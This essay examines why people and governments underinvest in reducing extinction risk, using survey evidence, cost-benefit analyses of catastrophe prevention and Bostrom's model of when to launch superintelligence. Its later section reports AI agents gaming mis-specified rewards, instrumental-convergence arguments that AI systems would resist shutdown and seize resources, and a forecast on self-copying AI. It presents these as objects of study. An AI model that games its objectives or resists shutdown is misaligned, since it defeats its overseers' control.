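The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term psychic numbing for people's failure to feel more as the number of victims grows. Quist reports Slovic's finding that sympathy can start to fade when there is a second victim. Persson and Savulescu would trace this to the small groups in which humans evolved.

In an experiment that Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic published in 2007, people received five dollars for filling in an unrelated questionnaire and could then give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced hunger, and gave an average of $2.38. Others read statistics about millions of hungry Africans and gave $1.14. A third group read about Rokia together with the statistics and gave $1.43, so learning the scale of the problem reduced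 what people gave.

Numbness to large numbers of victims might be a fault of perception. People might care about every victim but be unable to feel a large number, much as they can't see a distant building's true size. If so, they should correct themselves once they understand the illusion. Small and her colleagues tested this by telling some participants, before they donated, that people give more to a single identified victim than to statistical ones. Donations to Rokia, the identified girl, fell from $2.83 to $1.36, while donations to the statistical victims hardly changed, from $1.17 to $1.26. The participants became more consistent by giving less to Rokia. We would expect this if their concern for the many really was weak, although the short lesson may just have made them colder.

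An earlier study by Slovic and others suggests that people can misjudge numbers even when they see them. The researchers asked participants how many lives a medical research institute would have to save from a disease to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease killed 15,000 people a year, but 100,000 if it killed 290,000. Participants seemed to want the institute to solve a large share of the problem. Few of them would defend the view that saving 9,000 people is as good as saving 100,000, so this looks like an error by their own standards.

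A practical way to tell whether numbness is a mistake or reflects a person's values is to ask whether she would accept the correction. A donor who changes her mind when she sees the two figures together had the right values but misjudged the scale. If she understands the figures and still prefers to help Rokia, she is acting on her values. The experiments suggest that both kinds of donor exist, but they don't show how common each kind is.

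Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's remark that extinction belongs to a "separate magisterium", in which people who would never hurt a child wonder whether humanity deserves to survive. Later surveys suggest that this reaction is uncommon. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that only 7 to 9 per cent of their American and Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be good, while 66 to 70 per cent thought it would be bad and the rest thought it would be neither.

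### How extinction ranks against other goals

Coleman and colleagues also asked 251 Americans in 2024 to rank eight goals for society. Preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. Opinions varied more about extinction than about any other goal.

Disbelief in the risk does not explain this ranking well. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5 per cent among American participants and 15 per cent in a smaller Chinese sample. In an earlier survey of 80 specialists, the median was 6 per cent. Participants also did not think the problem was hopeless, since 92 per cent of one American sample believed that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

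Asked how likely extinction would have to be before it should be society's highest priority, participants gave a median answer of 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. Ord had thought just over 10 per cent would be enough. His defenders can reply that he described an asteroid with a known path and an obvious remedy, whereas the survey asked about extinction in general. People may also type "5 per cent" into a questionnaire without believing it the way they believe their house could burn down. But if giving that answer does not count as believing in the danger, Ord needs to explain what would.

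The answers were not very coherent either. In the American sample that gave the 30 per cent figure, 63 per cent agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority. Yet 71 per cent set a threshold above their own estimate, which implies that it should not be, so at least a third of the participants contradicted themselves. People apparently agree that extinction comes first when asked about it alone, but put it behind hospitals and schools when they have to choose.

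The same participants may have greatly overestimated how much the world already spends on reducing extinction risk. Their median guess was 2 per cent of humanity's income, or roughly 2 trillion dollars a year, and they wanted it to spend 11 per cent. In Ord's comparison, the world spends less on this than on ice cream, a market worth about 60 billion dollars, or less than a tenth of 1 per cent of world income. The participants' guess was therefore at least twenty times too high, unless they were counting clean energy, which would make it closer. This mistake could make the public complacent, and it would be easy to correct in an experiment.

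Coleman and colleagues tried two other corrections. They first asked some of 1,000 Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Thinking about the city lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent. This was still far from proportional to the number of lives at stake. The world's 8 billion people are 8,000 times as many as the city's million, so someone who set a threshold of 10 per cent for the city and simply multiplied lives by probability would set one of about 0.001 per cent for the world. Although the threshold fell, participants did not give extinction any more priority over healthcare, education and other current concerns.

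In the other experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. Most of them learned the method. The training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 per cent to 5 per cent, but it did not change their priorities or thresholds. This is evidence against the idea that better reasoning would be enough, though the training gave participants no new information about the dangers themselves.

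People's answers about prioritising extinction prevention may be unstable, although Coleman and colleagues suspect that people's priorities are relatively fixed. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction, the control group averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, two months later. The questions were nearly the same, but participants in the first experiment had just imagined a risk that was certain to kill everyone if it happened, while those in the second had begun by estimating how likely extinction was. Differences between the samples may also have contributed. Whatever the cause, the gap between the control groups was much larger than the effect of either correction.

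### Concern for future generations

Most people seem to think that future lives have some value. Coleman's participants named the duty to protect future generations as one of the strongest reasons extinction would be bad, along with the loss of human progress and the pain of those who would die. In nine experiments with 5,776 participants, published in 2022, Caviola and three other colleagues found that people generally thought it good to create new happy people. A strict person-affecting view, on which nobody loses anything by never being born, therefore describes public opinion poorly.

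How much weight people give to future lives is harder to establish. Behaviour is a poor guide, because rising emissions may reflect a collective-action problem, and parents who have few children may care about them intensely. The economist Maureen Cropper and colleagues asked people directly in a survey published in 1994. The typical respondent valued saving one person today as much as saving 45 people in 100 years. This implies a discount of almost 4 per cent a year, more than twice the 1.5 per cent that Nordhaus used for the passage of time alone. But some respondents expected future technology to save those people anyway, so their answers don't necessarily mean that they valued later lives less. The psychologist Shane Frederick asked the question in several other ways in 2003 and got widely different answers, some of which gave future lives the same weight as present ones.

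## 2021 to 2026: whether informed self-interest would be enough

The surveys don't establish how much people care about future generations. That may not matter much, because even people who care only about themselves might have good reason to pay for much more protection than they get. Shulman and Thornley tested this idea with cost-benefit analysis, the method American agencies use to judge rules on road safety and pollution. They asked how much the US government should spend to prevent a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

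### The value of a statistical life

Like the earlier worked example, their analysis prices small reductions in risk using the value of a statistical life. Economists can estimate this value by asking people what they would pay to reduce a risk, as European agencies tend to do, or by inferring it from people's behavior, as American agencies do, mainly using wages. Suppose workers want an extra $1,180 a year to take a job that carries an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year but is otherwise identical. Ten thousand of these workers would together receive an extra $11.8 million a year, and on average one of them would die from the added risk. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021.

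Hardly anyone would accept certain death for 11.8 million dollars. The figure also depends on how dangerous workers believe their jobs are, so it will be too low if they underestimate the danger. But it measures only how much people value their own safety, so it suits a test of self-interest.

### A programme costing 400 billion dollars

Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent, so the combined risk is about 17 per cent. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85 per cent per decade. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion out of 9 billion people would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of killing the average American. The average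 American therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of dying this way within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Their programme would run for a decade. Most of the money would go towards protecting against pandemics, including 176 billion dollars for vaccines, protective equipment and other measures from President Biden's 2023 budget request. Another 122 billion would pay for a network that searches waterways and sewage for the genetic traces of new germs. They allow 10 billion for reducing nuclear risk and 10 billion for AI safety and governance. The total is about 320 billion dollars, which they round up to 400 billion.

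Shulman and Thornley assume that all this would lower the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying 0.1 per cent by 5/9 and by 330 million Americans gives 181,500 lives saved on average. At 7 million dollars each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars. They then discount this by 7 per cent a year for ten years, as if the government paid everything at the start and the protection arrived only at the end, which leaves 646 billion dollars. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, a share worth about 517 billion dollars.

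Each American would therefore pay about 1,200 dollars over the decade for protection worth almost 2,000. The programme would be worth funding even if the government counted only the benefits to Americans alive today.

### How much depends on the inputs

The assumed risk reduction is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of possible worlds that fit the present evidence. They find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, but they cite no measurement. The table shows how the programme's value changes with this and other inputs.

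| Change to the main calculation | Value of the programme |
|---|---|
| No change | $646 billion |
| Risk falls by only 0.05 points | $323 billion |
| Risk falls by only 0.01 points | $65 billion |
| A statistical life is worth $11.8 million | $1,089 billion |
| The discount rate is 3 per cent | $945 billion |
| A cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life and a 3 per cent rate | $8,050 billion |

The programme breaks even if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points, which means preventing a catastrophe in about one world in 1,600. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points a better estimate than 0.1, and with that figure and the other inputs in the last row, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost. A sceptic who thinks the programme would prevent a catastrophe in only one world in 10,000 would reject it on the main assumptions. Such a sceptic could agree with Shulman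 and Thornley about what a life is worth and whose lives count, and disagree only about how well the measures work.

For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley offer a second argument that doesn't rely on forecasts of unprecedented events. Economists have estimated that COVID-19 cost the United States about 16 trillion dollars. Pandemics that bad happen about once a century, so the yearly risk is about 1 per cent. Cutting that risk by a fifth would be worth 32 billion dollars a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost. These estimates are much better supported than those for the risk of human extinction, though the one-fifth reduction is still a guess.

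### Ord's objections

Ord welcomed the project but doubted, in an online discussion with Thornley, that the numbers would secure enough money. His first worry was about countries other than the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people, and he thought its government valued a life at about a fifth as much, so its benefit would be about a twenty-fifth of the American one. Even on the most favourable assumptions in the table, Britain's benefit would be about 320 billion dollars, less than the programme would cost.

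Thornley answered that countries could share the cost. Ord objected that international agreements are hard to reach even when every party would gain. Thornley agreed but took some hope from the Montreal Protocol, which the United States had reason to support even if it acted alone. Without such agreements, national self-interest might be enough for the United States but not for most other countries.

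Ord also pointed out that a government should judge each part of a programme separately. If the most effective 200 billion dollars of spending achieves three-quarters of the risk reduction, then on the main assumptions that half of the programme is worth 485 billion dollars. The other half is worth only 161 billion, less than it costs, so the government should fund only the first half. Thornley accepted this but replied that he and Shulman had chosen cautious figures at almost every step. If the whole programme cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, even the less effective half would be worth about 800 billion.

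Ord added that analysts usually distrust large spending decisions based on educated guesses. Thornley said that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high. That is fair, but these guesses may be biased. Many of the people who estimate extinction risks chose the subject because they already thought the risks were high.

### What the calculation rules out

If the calculation is even roughly right, a government that cared only about its living citizens would spend far more than the United States does, so narrow concern alone can't explain the low spending. Shulman and Thornley put American spending on biosecurity at about 3 billion dollars in 2019, much of it unsuited to the worst threats, and spending to prevent an AI catastrophe at less than 100 million dollars a year.

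Ruling out one explanation doesn't prove the other. After 2020, every member of Congress knew that a pandemic could happen and roughly what it would cost. Yet a 2022 bill on preventing pandemics contained only about $2 billion in new spending, and Congress dropped a separate $2.7 billion when it turned a larger bill into the Inflation Reduction Act. Factual ignorance explains these decisions poorly, although some members may have doubted that the money would achieve much.

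Values still matter for measures that do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley's example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. A selfish taxpayer would have almost no chance of a place in it, so she would not pay for it. But if Americans gave an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government would have $1.65 billion a year to spend on refuges.

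Shulman and Thornley argue that self-interest already justifies the most effective measures, and that greater concern for the future would add little safety because each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered germ starts an outbreak and a 10 per cent chance that the outbreak then destroys civilisation, making the total risk 1 per cent. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of an outbreak would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk. A detection network that then halves the chance of an outbreak destroying civilisation would remove only another 0.25. The argument is plausible when precautions cost only money, but less so when they also delay something people badly want.

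### Why governments fail their own test

American agencies have had to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations since the Reagan administration, so a government that underspends on preventing catastrophes doesn't meet its own standard. Shulman and Thornley attribute this underspending to the difficulty of imagining such events, widespread ignorance of the risks, and weak incentives for campaigners and politicians.

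Even after its cost, the programme would leave each American about 750 dollars better off. If one person's year of unpaid campaigning has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting it adopted, she can expect to gain 75 cents and the country 246 million dollars. She would be foolish to campaign out of self-interest, even though every American would benefit if she did. So people could know the facts and want the programme for selfish reasons, but still never get it.

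Voters could solve the problem by rewarding politicians who prepare for disasters, since voting takes little effort. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters do this by comparing presidential election results in American counties with federal spending on natural disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but not where it had spent more on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevents about 15 dollars of later damage.

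A president who wants to be re-elected therefore has good reason to spend on relief after a flood rather than on preparation before it. Narrow concern is unlikely to explain why voters didn't reward preparation, because it would have protected their own homes. They may not have known about it, or may have cared too little about their own future. Voters can also credit a president for a relief cheque much more easily than for a flood that never happened. Healy and Malhotra studied real elections rather than running an experiment, so other differences between counties may have affected their results.

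The same incentive is even weaker for extinction because no voters would be left to punish a government that had allowed it, whereas a government that neglects flood defences risks blame after a flood.

### What selfish people should spend on AI risk

The economist Charles Jones (2025) made a similar argument about AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He observed that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its income during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a virus that threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of its people. Many specialists think the danger from AI is at least as great.

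If a statistical life is worth 10 million dollars, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person. That is more than a year's national income per American, so the amount people would pay for safety would stop rising in proportion to the risk well before this point, because their money is limited. How much they should spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. If nobody knows how to make AI safer, a selfish person should spend nothing on it, however frightened she is.

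Jones tried many assumptions about how well the spending would work and found that, in a wide range of cases, spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year was justified even if future generations counted for nothing. For the United States that would be about 300 billion dollars a year, thousands of times the amount Shulman and Thornley reported. The result strengthens their case that narrow concern is not the only reason humanity fails to reduce these risks, but technical ignorance could still justify much lower spending.

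### When more danger means less reason to act

Growiec and Prettner expect a greater risk of extinction to make people more impatient, but the effect is different for selfish people than for people who care about their descendants. Suppose that each year a person has a 2 per cent chance of dying from ordinary causes and humanity has a 0.2 per cent chance of going extinct. If she is selfish, she discounts the future by both risks, or about 2.2 per cent a year. If she cares equally about every generation of her family, and births replace deaths, she discounts it by only 0.2 per cent, because her descendants will be there to enjoy what she misses.

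If both people come to believe that the extinction risk is 1 per cent a year, the selfish person's discount rate rises by about a third, to about 3 per cent, while the other person's rises fivefold, to about 1 per cent. The second person was patient because she cared about her descendants, and learning of the greater risk makes her much less patient.

Even with this effect, the value of Shulman and Thornley's programme would be well above its cost. Discounting its benefits by an extra 2 per cent a year for the risk of extinction would lower their value only from 646 billion dollars to about 528 billion. Growiec and Prettner also make an exception for measures that people believe will reduce the risk, since approving them would make the future more certain again. Their paradox is a bigger problem for projects that pay off over many decades, or that few people expect to work.

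In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad reaches a related conclusion about the very long future. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. A world that has just survived a century can expect a future worth v/r, counting the century it has reached. That is only five centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20 per cent, but a thousand centuries' worth if it is 0.1 per cent.

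Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, so that humanity's chance of surviving rises by f × r. Multiplying that by v/r gives the policy's value:

f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. Cutting the risk by a fixed amount is worth less in a dangerous world, because something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards. A cut of one percentage point is worth 5 centuries if the usual risk is 0.2 per cent, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20 per cent.

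The result holds under some generous changes to the model. If the value of each century grows linearly, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 50 times the present century when the risk per century is 0.2 per cent, but only half the present century when it is 20 per cent. The best way to avoid the result is to assume that the danger is temporary. If the risk falls to 0.01 per cent per century once humanity survives this one, a cut of one percentage point now is worth 100 centuries. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a fall is weak.

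He disputes that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but he accepts that it is worthwhile. A tenth of a century of human existence is still an enormous benefit. Persistent danger also barely weakens a selfish person's reasons to act now, because she hardly cares what happens in the 2200s. On this point, the argument from self-interest is stronger than the argument from concern for the distant future.

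### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Self-interest protects less reliably against a dangerous technology that might also save lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when humanity should launch an AI far more capable than people. He takes a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of existing people count. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal if untreated, since ageing and disease will kill everyone now alive if nothing changes.

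His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching increases life expectancy if:

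(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Someone who expected to live another 40 years without superintelligence, or 1,400 years if it arrived safely, would accept up to a 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent, chance that everyone dies if she only wanted to maximise her expected years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. With the 1,400-year figure, the limit falls to about 44 per cent if she discounts her own future by 3 per cent a year, because most of those years are then too distant to matter much.

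Bostrom's later models let people wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting has a price, since about one person in 40 dies each year. The best waiting time, t, is:

t = (1/s) × ln[p(m + s) / (m − n)]

Here p is the risk of launching today and s is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m before the launch (1/40) and n after a successful one (1/1,400), and ln is the natural logarithm. If p is 50 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, s is 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Waiting another year would lower it by almost 2 percentage points, but deaths during that year would roughly cancel the benefit.

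The waiting times below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and all assume the same starting risk and rate of progress. The remaining risks follow from those times.

| What people care about | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Years of life, discounted by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| The same, if life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
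| The same, if each extra year adds less value than the last | 8.4 years | 21% |

The last row accounts for most people's caution about gambling with their lives. Few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. This caution lengthens the wait, but people would still accept a one-in-five chance of extinction.

Bostrom also considers models in which safety work goes fastest just after developers have built a capable system but before they release it, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best policy in many of these cases is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years. If medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait longer. He warns that a badly managed pause might push the work into secret or military projects, and says the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

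### The case against the gamble

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom thinks that this caveat lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but only for others already alive. Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

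Another criticism starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of failure can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies counts the same as a certainty that 97 per cent of people die while the rest live for 1,400 years. Anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival should prefer the second option, because the survivors could have descendants, yet most people would find it monstrous. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a dangerous technology to develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. That is a good reason to reject the second option, but it doesn't make the first attractive.

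Adding concern for humanity's survival to the simplest model sharply lowers the highest risk a person should accept. Suppose humanity would certainly survive without superintelligence. If its survival matters to her as much as her own 1,400 years of life, the limit falls from 97 to 49 per cent. If it matters ten times as much, the limit is 9 per cent, and if it matters a hundred times as much, 1 per cent. Other threats to humanity would raise these limits, because refusing to launch would no longer guarantee survival.

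Bostrom can fairly reply that he set out to explore only one moral view. That view is still useful for this dispute because it describes the perfectly informed, perfectly selfish public that Shulman and Thornley's argument relies on. Most people in surveys attach some value to future generations, so Bostrom's models describe the public as a whole poorly. They may better describe an old or seriously ill person with little time to wait.

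### Paying for safety and waiting for it

The two calculations give different results because they involve different sacrifices. In Shulman and Thornley's calculation, each American pays about $1,200, whereas people who delay superintelligence in Bostrom's model give up a chance of living for centuries. A selfish person should be much more willing to pay for safety than to delay superintelligence for it.

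In Bostrom's simplest timing model, when the risk is already low, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts extinction risk by about 2.4 percentage points. A cut of 0.1 points, the same size as the cut Shulman and Thornley would spend $400 billion to achieve, would justify a delay of only about two weeks. A person who valued humanity's survival a hundred times as much as her own extended life would accept a delay of about four years for the same cut.

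Jones found in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), that how much extinction risk people would accept from AI depends on what they stand to gain. In one example, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. If people gained the same satisfaction each time their income doubled, they should use the AI for 40 years, accepting about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income lost its value faster, they should hardly use it at all. Rich people have little reason to risk their lives for a second house. But an extra decade of healthy life may be worth as much to them as to anyone else, and Bostrom notes that people in Jones's model accept much more risk once AI also lowers death rates.

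Self-interested people can also disagree about how much risk to accept. If superintelligence added only 20 years to everyone's life, a student with 60 years left should accept at most a 25 per cent risk of dying from it, while a pensioner with 10 years left should accept up to 67 per cent. Even if they agreed on every fact about AI and cared only about themselves, they would vote differently on a pause. They would have much less reason to disagree about safety research that costs each of them a few dollars and doesn't delay superintelligence.

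## 2022 to 2026: what experts and the public understand about AI risk

In Bostrom's and Jones's models, people know how likely AI is to kill them and how quickly research would lower that chance, but real people know neither. Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI is an existential danger, and nobody has a proven way to make it safe if it is. Voters and officials may know even less than researchers.

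### Why nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe

Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers until the system scores well on its tasks. Nobody can yet read those numbers well enough to predict what the system will do in a new situation. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that researchers could not explain in human terms how such systems reach their decisions, and that no existing technique gave quantitative guarantees of safety.

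Training can go wrong even on simple tasks. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a simulated agent whose designers rewarded the wrong thing, having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent was correctly rewarded for opening chests with keys but learned a different goal. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

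None of these designers made a mistake because they cared too little about tomatoes or chests. Similarly, if every executive and voter suddenly cared equally about all future people, they would still lack the technical knowledge to check the goals of a system more intelligent than they are. Values affect how much money and talent go into the research that could provide this knowledge, and whether people are willing to wait for the results. A cautious enough society could also avoid the danger without this knowledge, by not building such systems.

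*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68 per cent of the AI researchers surveyed said the field should give safety a higher priority, compared with 47 per cent in a similar survey in 2016.

### What AI researchers expect

The best-known estimates of AI risk come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. Researchers gave a median probability of 10 per cent, and an average of 18.3 per cent, that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median in 2023 was 5 per cent. Across three wordings of the question, 51 per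 cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

Only about a tenth of the 19,874 invited researchers replied, and 51 per cent of those who did gave a figure of at least 10 per cent. If everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, the share among all invited researchers would be about 5 per cent. If they would all have given a figure of at least 10 per cent, it would be about 95 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't rule them out. It also probably included too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

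The wording of the questions is another problem. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking about extinction in this way encourages people to take the idea seriously. The 2023 round allows a partial check. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on the question. The share varied noticeably, but the concern doesn't depend on one wording.

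Wording mattered far more in the questions about timing. In the latest round, researchers thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so the two dates seem inconsistent. Since the answers to such similar questions were 56 years apart, the researchers probably don't have a precise chance of extinction in mind either.

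Researchers who accept that there is a danger disagree on policy. When AI Impacts asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. Yet 72 per cent wanted more safety research. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers. Almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The samples differ too much to show whether opinion had changed.

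Several prominent specialists gave estimates of the risk from AI in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate". But he added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. These figures reflect how worried the specialists are and don't come from a calculation that others could check.

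### Does learning about AI safety make experts worry?

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that those least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with concepts used to argue for it. This is what we would expect if ignorance explains why some experts are calm. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would find some of the same things useful, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources. Field also found that experts tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they may be unable to control.

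Field's result suggests that explaining the concepts would make more experts worry. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so concern may come before familiarity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how strong this kind of selection can be. Before a talk at Harvard began, the audience put the risk at 50.5 per cent on average, whereas researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey averaged 16.2 per cent. The questions and dates differed slightly, but people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most to begin with.

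A third factor could also produce both knowledge and concern. Someone who takes a job in AI safety will learn its vocabulary and work with worried colleagues, who may influence her more than the concepts do. Worried writers also developed many of these concepts. Similarly, people who can explain transubstantiation are probably more likely than others to be Catholic, but explaining it to an atheist seldom converts him. To find out whether knowledge causes concern, a researcher would have to teach the concepts to randomly chosen experts and compare their concern with that of the rest.

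### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to such a test. In 2023 it brought together 22 people for eight weeks of discussion and forecasting, and it published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Half the participants were specialists worried about AI. The other half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The two groups read each other's arguments and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

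| Median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

After two months, the worried group's estimate was still more than 160 times as high as the sceptics'. Many participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. The sceptics had spent weeks considering ideas that most of Field's experts had never encountered, yet they hardly changed their estimates. This counts against the simplest interpretation of his result, although 22 people chosen because they disagreed can't represent all experts.

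The two groups mostly agreed about the next few years. They disagreed about how quickly AI would overtake people after that, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and which side had to prove its case. The sceptics thought such an extraordinary claim needed very strong evidence, while the worried group thought creating something more capable than people was dangerous unless shown otherwise. One of the most useful questions they found was whether independent testers would discover, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between them by only about one point.

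The two groups were much closer when asked about a longer period and a broader set of harms. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within a thousand years. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon AI would do serious harm and whether people would survive it.

A calculation like the earlier one about Ann and Bill shows why discussion achieved so little. To move a sceptic from 0.12 to 20 per cent, new evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if the danger were real as if it weren't. The scientific report in that example was four times as likely, so the sceptic would need about four independent reports of that strength. No such evidence existed in 2023, when people mostly discussed theoretical arguments and systems that nobody had built.

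The result counts against the idea that spreading existing knowledge would bring people into agreement, which the information deficit model assumes about climate change. Either one group weighed the evidence badly or the evidence was compatible with both views, so the participants needed something other than more of the same facts to agree. The values explanation doesn't explain the disagreement either, because the participants were estimating a probability, and a person can care deeply about humanity and still think that AI is unlikely to destroy it.

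More thinking may not settle the question either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, the systems behind chatbots. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates but widened their uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk. Since these models learn from human writing, their answers reflect human opinion more than they provide independent evidence.

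### Is there a failure to explain?

If the sceptics are right, there may be little wrong with how humanity is responding. Thorstad, who disputed the astronomical value of reducing existential risk, also thinks that one of the main arguments for danger from AI is weak. The argument is that power helps with almost any goal (instrumental convergence), so a very capable system would try to gain it, and would take it from people permanently if they stood in its way.

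Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that AI systems would therefore seize it from humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Nor is every flawed goal dangerous, since a system that slightly overvalued green tea would pose no threat. An argument for existential catastrophe has to show that many AI systems would seek power so strongly, and give so little weight to people's welfare, that they would disempower all of humanity to get it.

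Some researchers have tried to prove the stronger claim mathematically by counting possible goals. Suppose an agent can be switched off or reach any of nine other outcomes, and each of the ten is equally likely to be its favourite. It then has a 90 per cent chance of preferring to stay on. Thorstad objects that training doesn't pick goals at random. There are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the street and only a few to help her, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

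Thorstad also thinks that language models understand instructions too well to repeat the mistakes of simpler systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so it can test treatments. When Thorstad suggested this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that the present level of political concern needs a much stronger argument.

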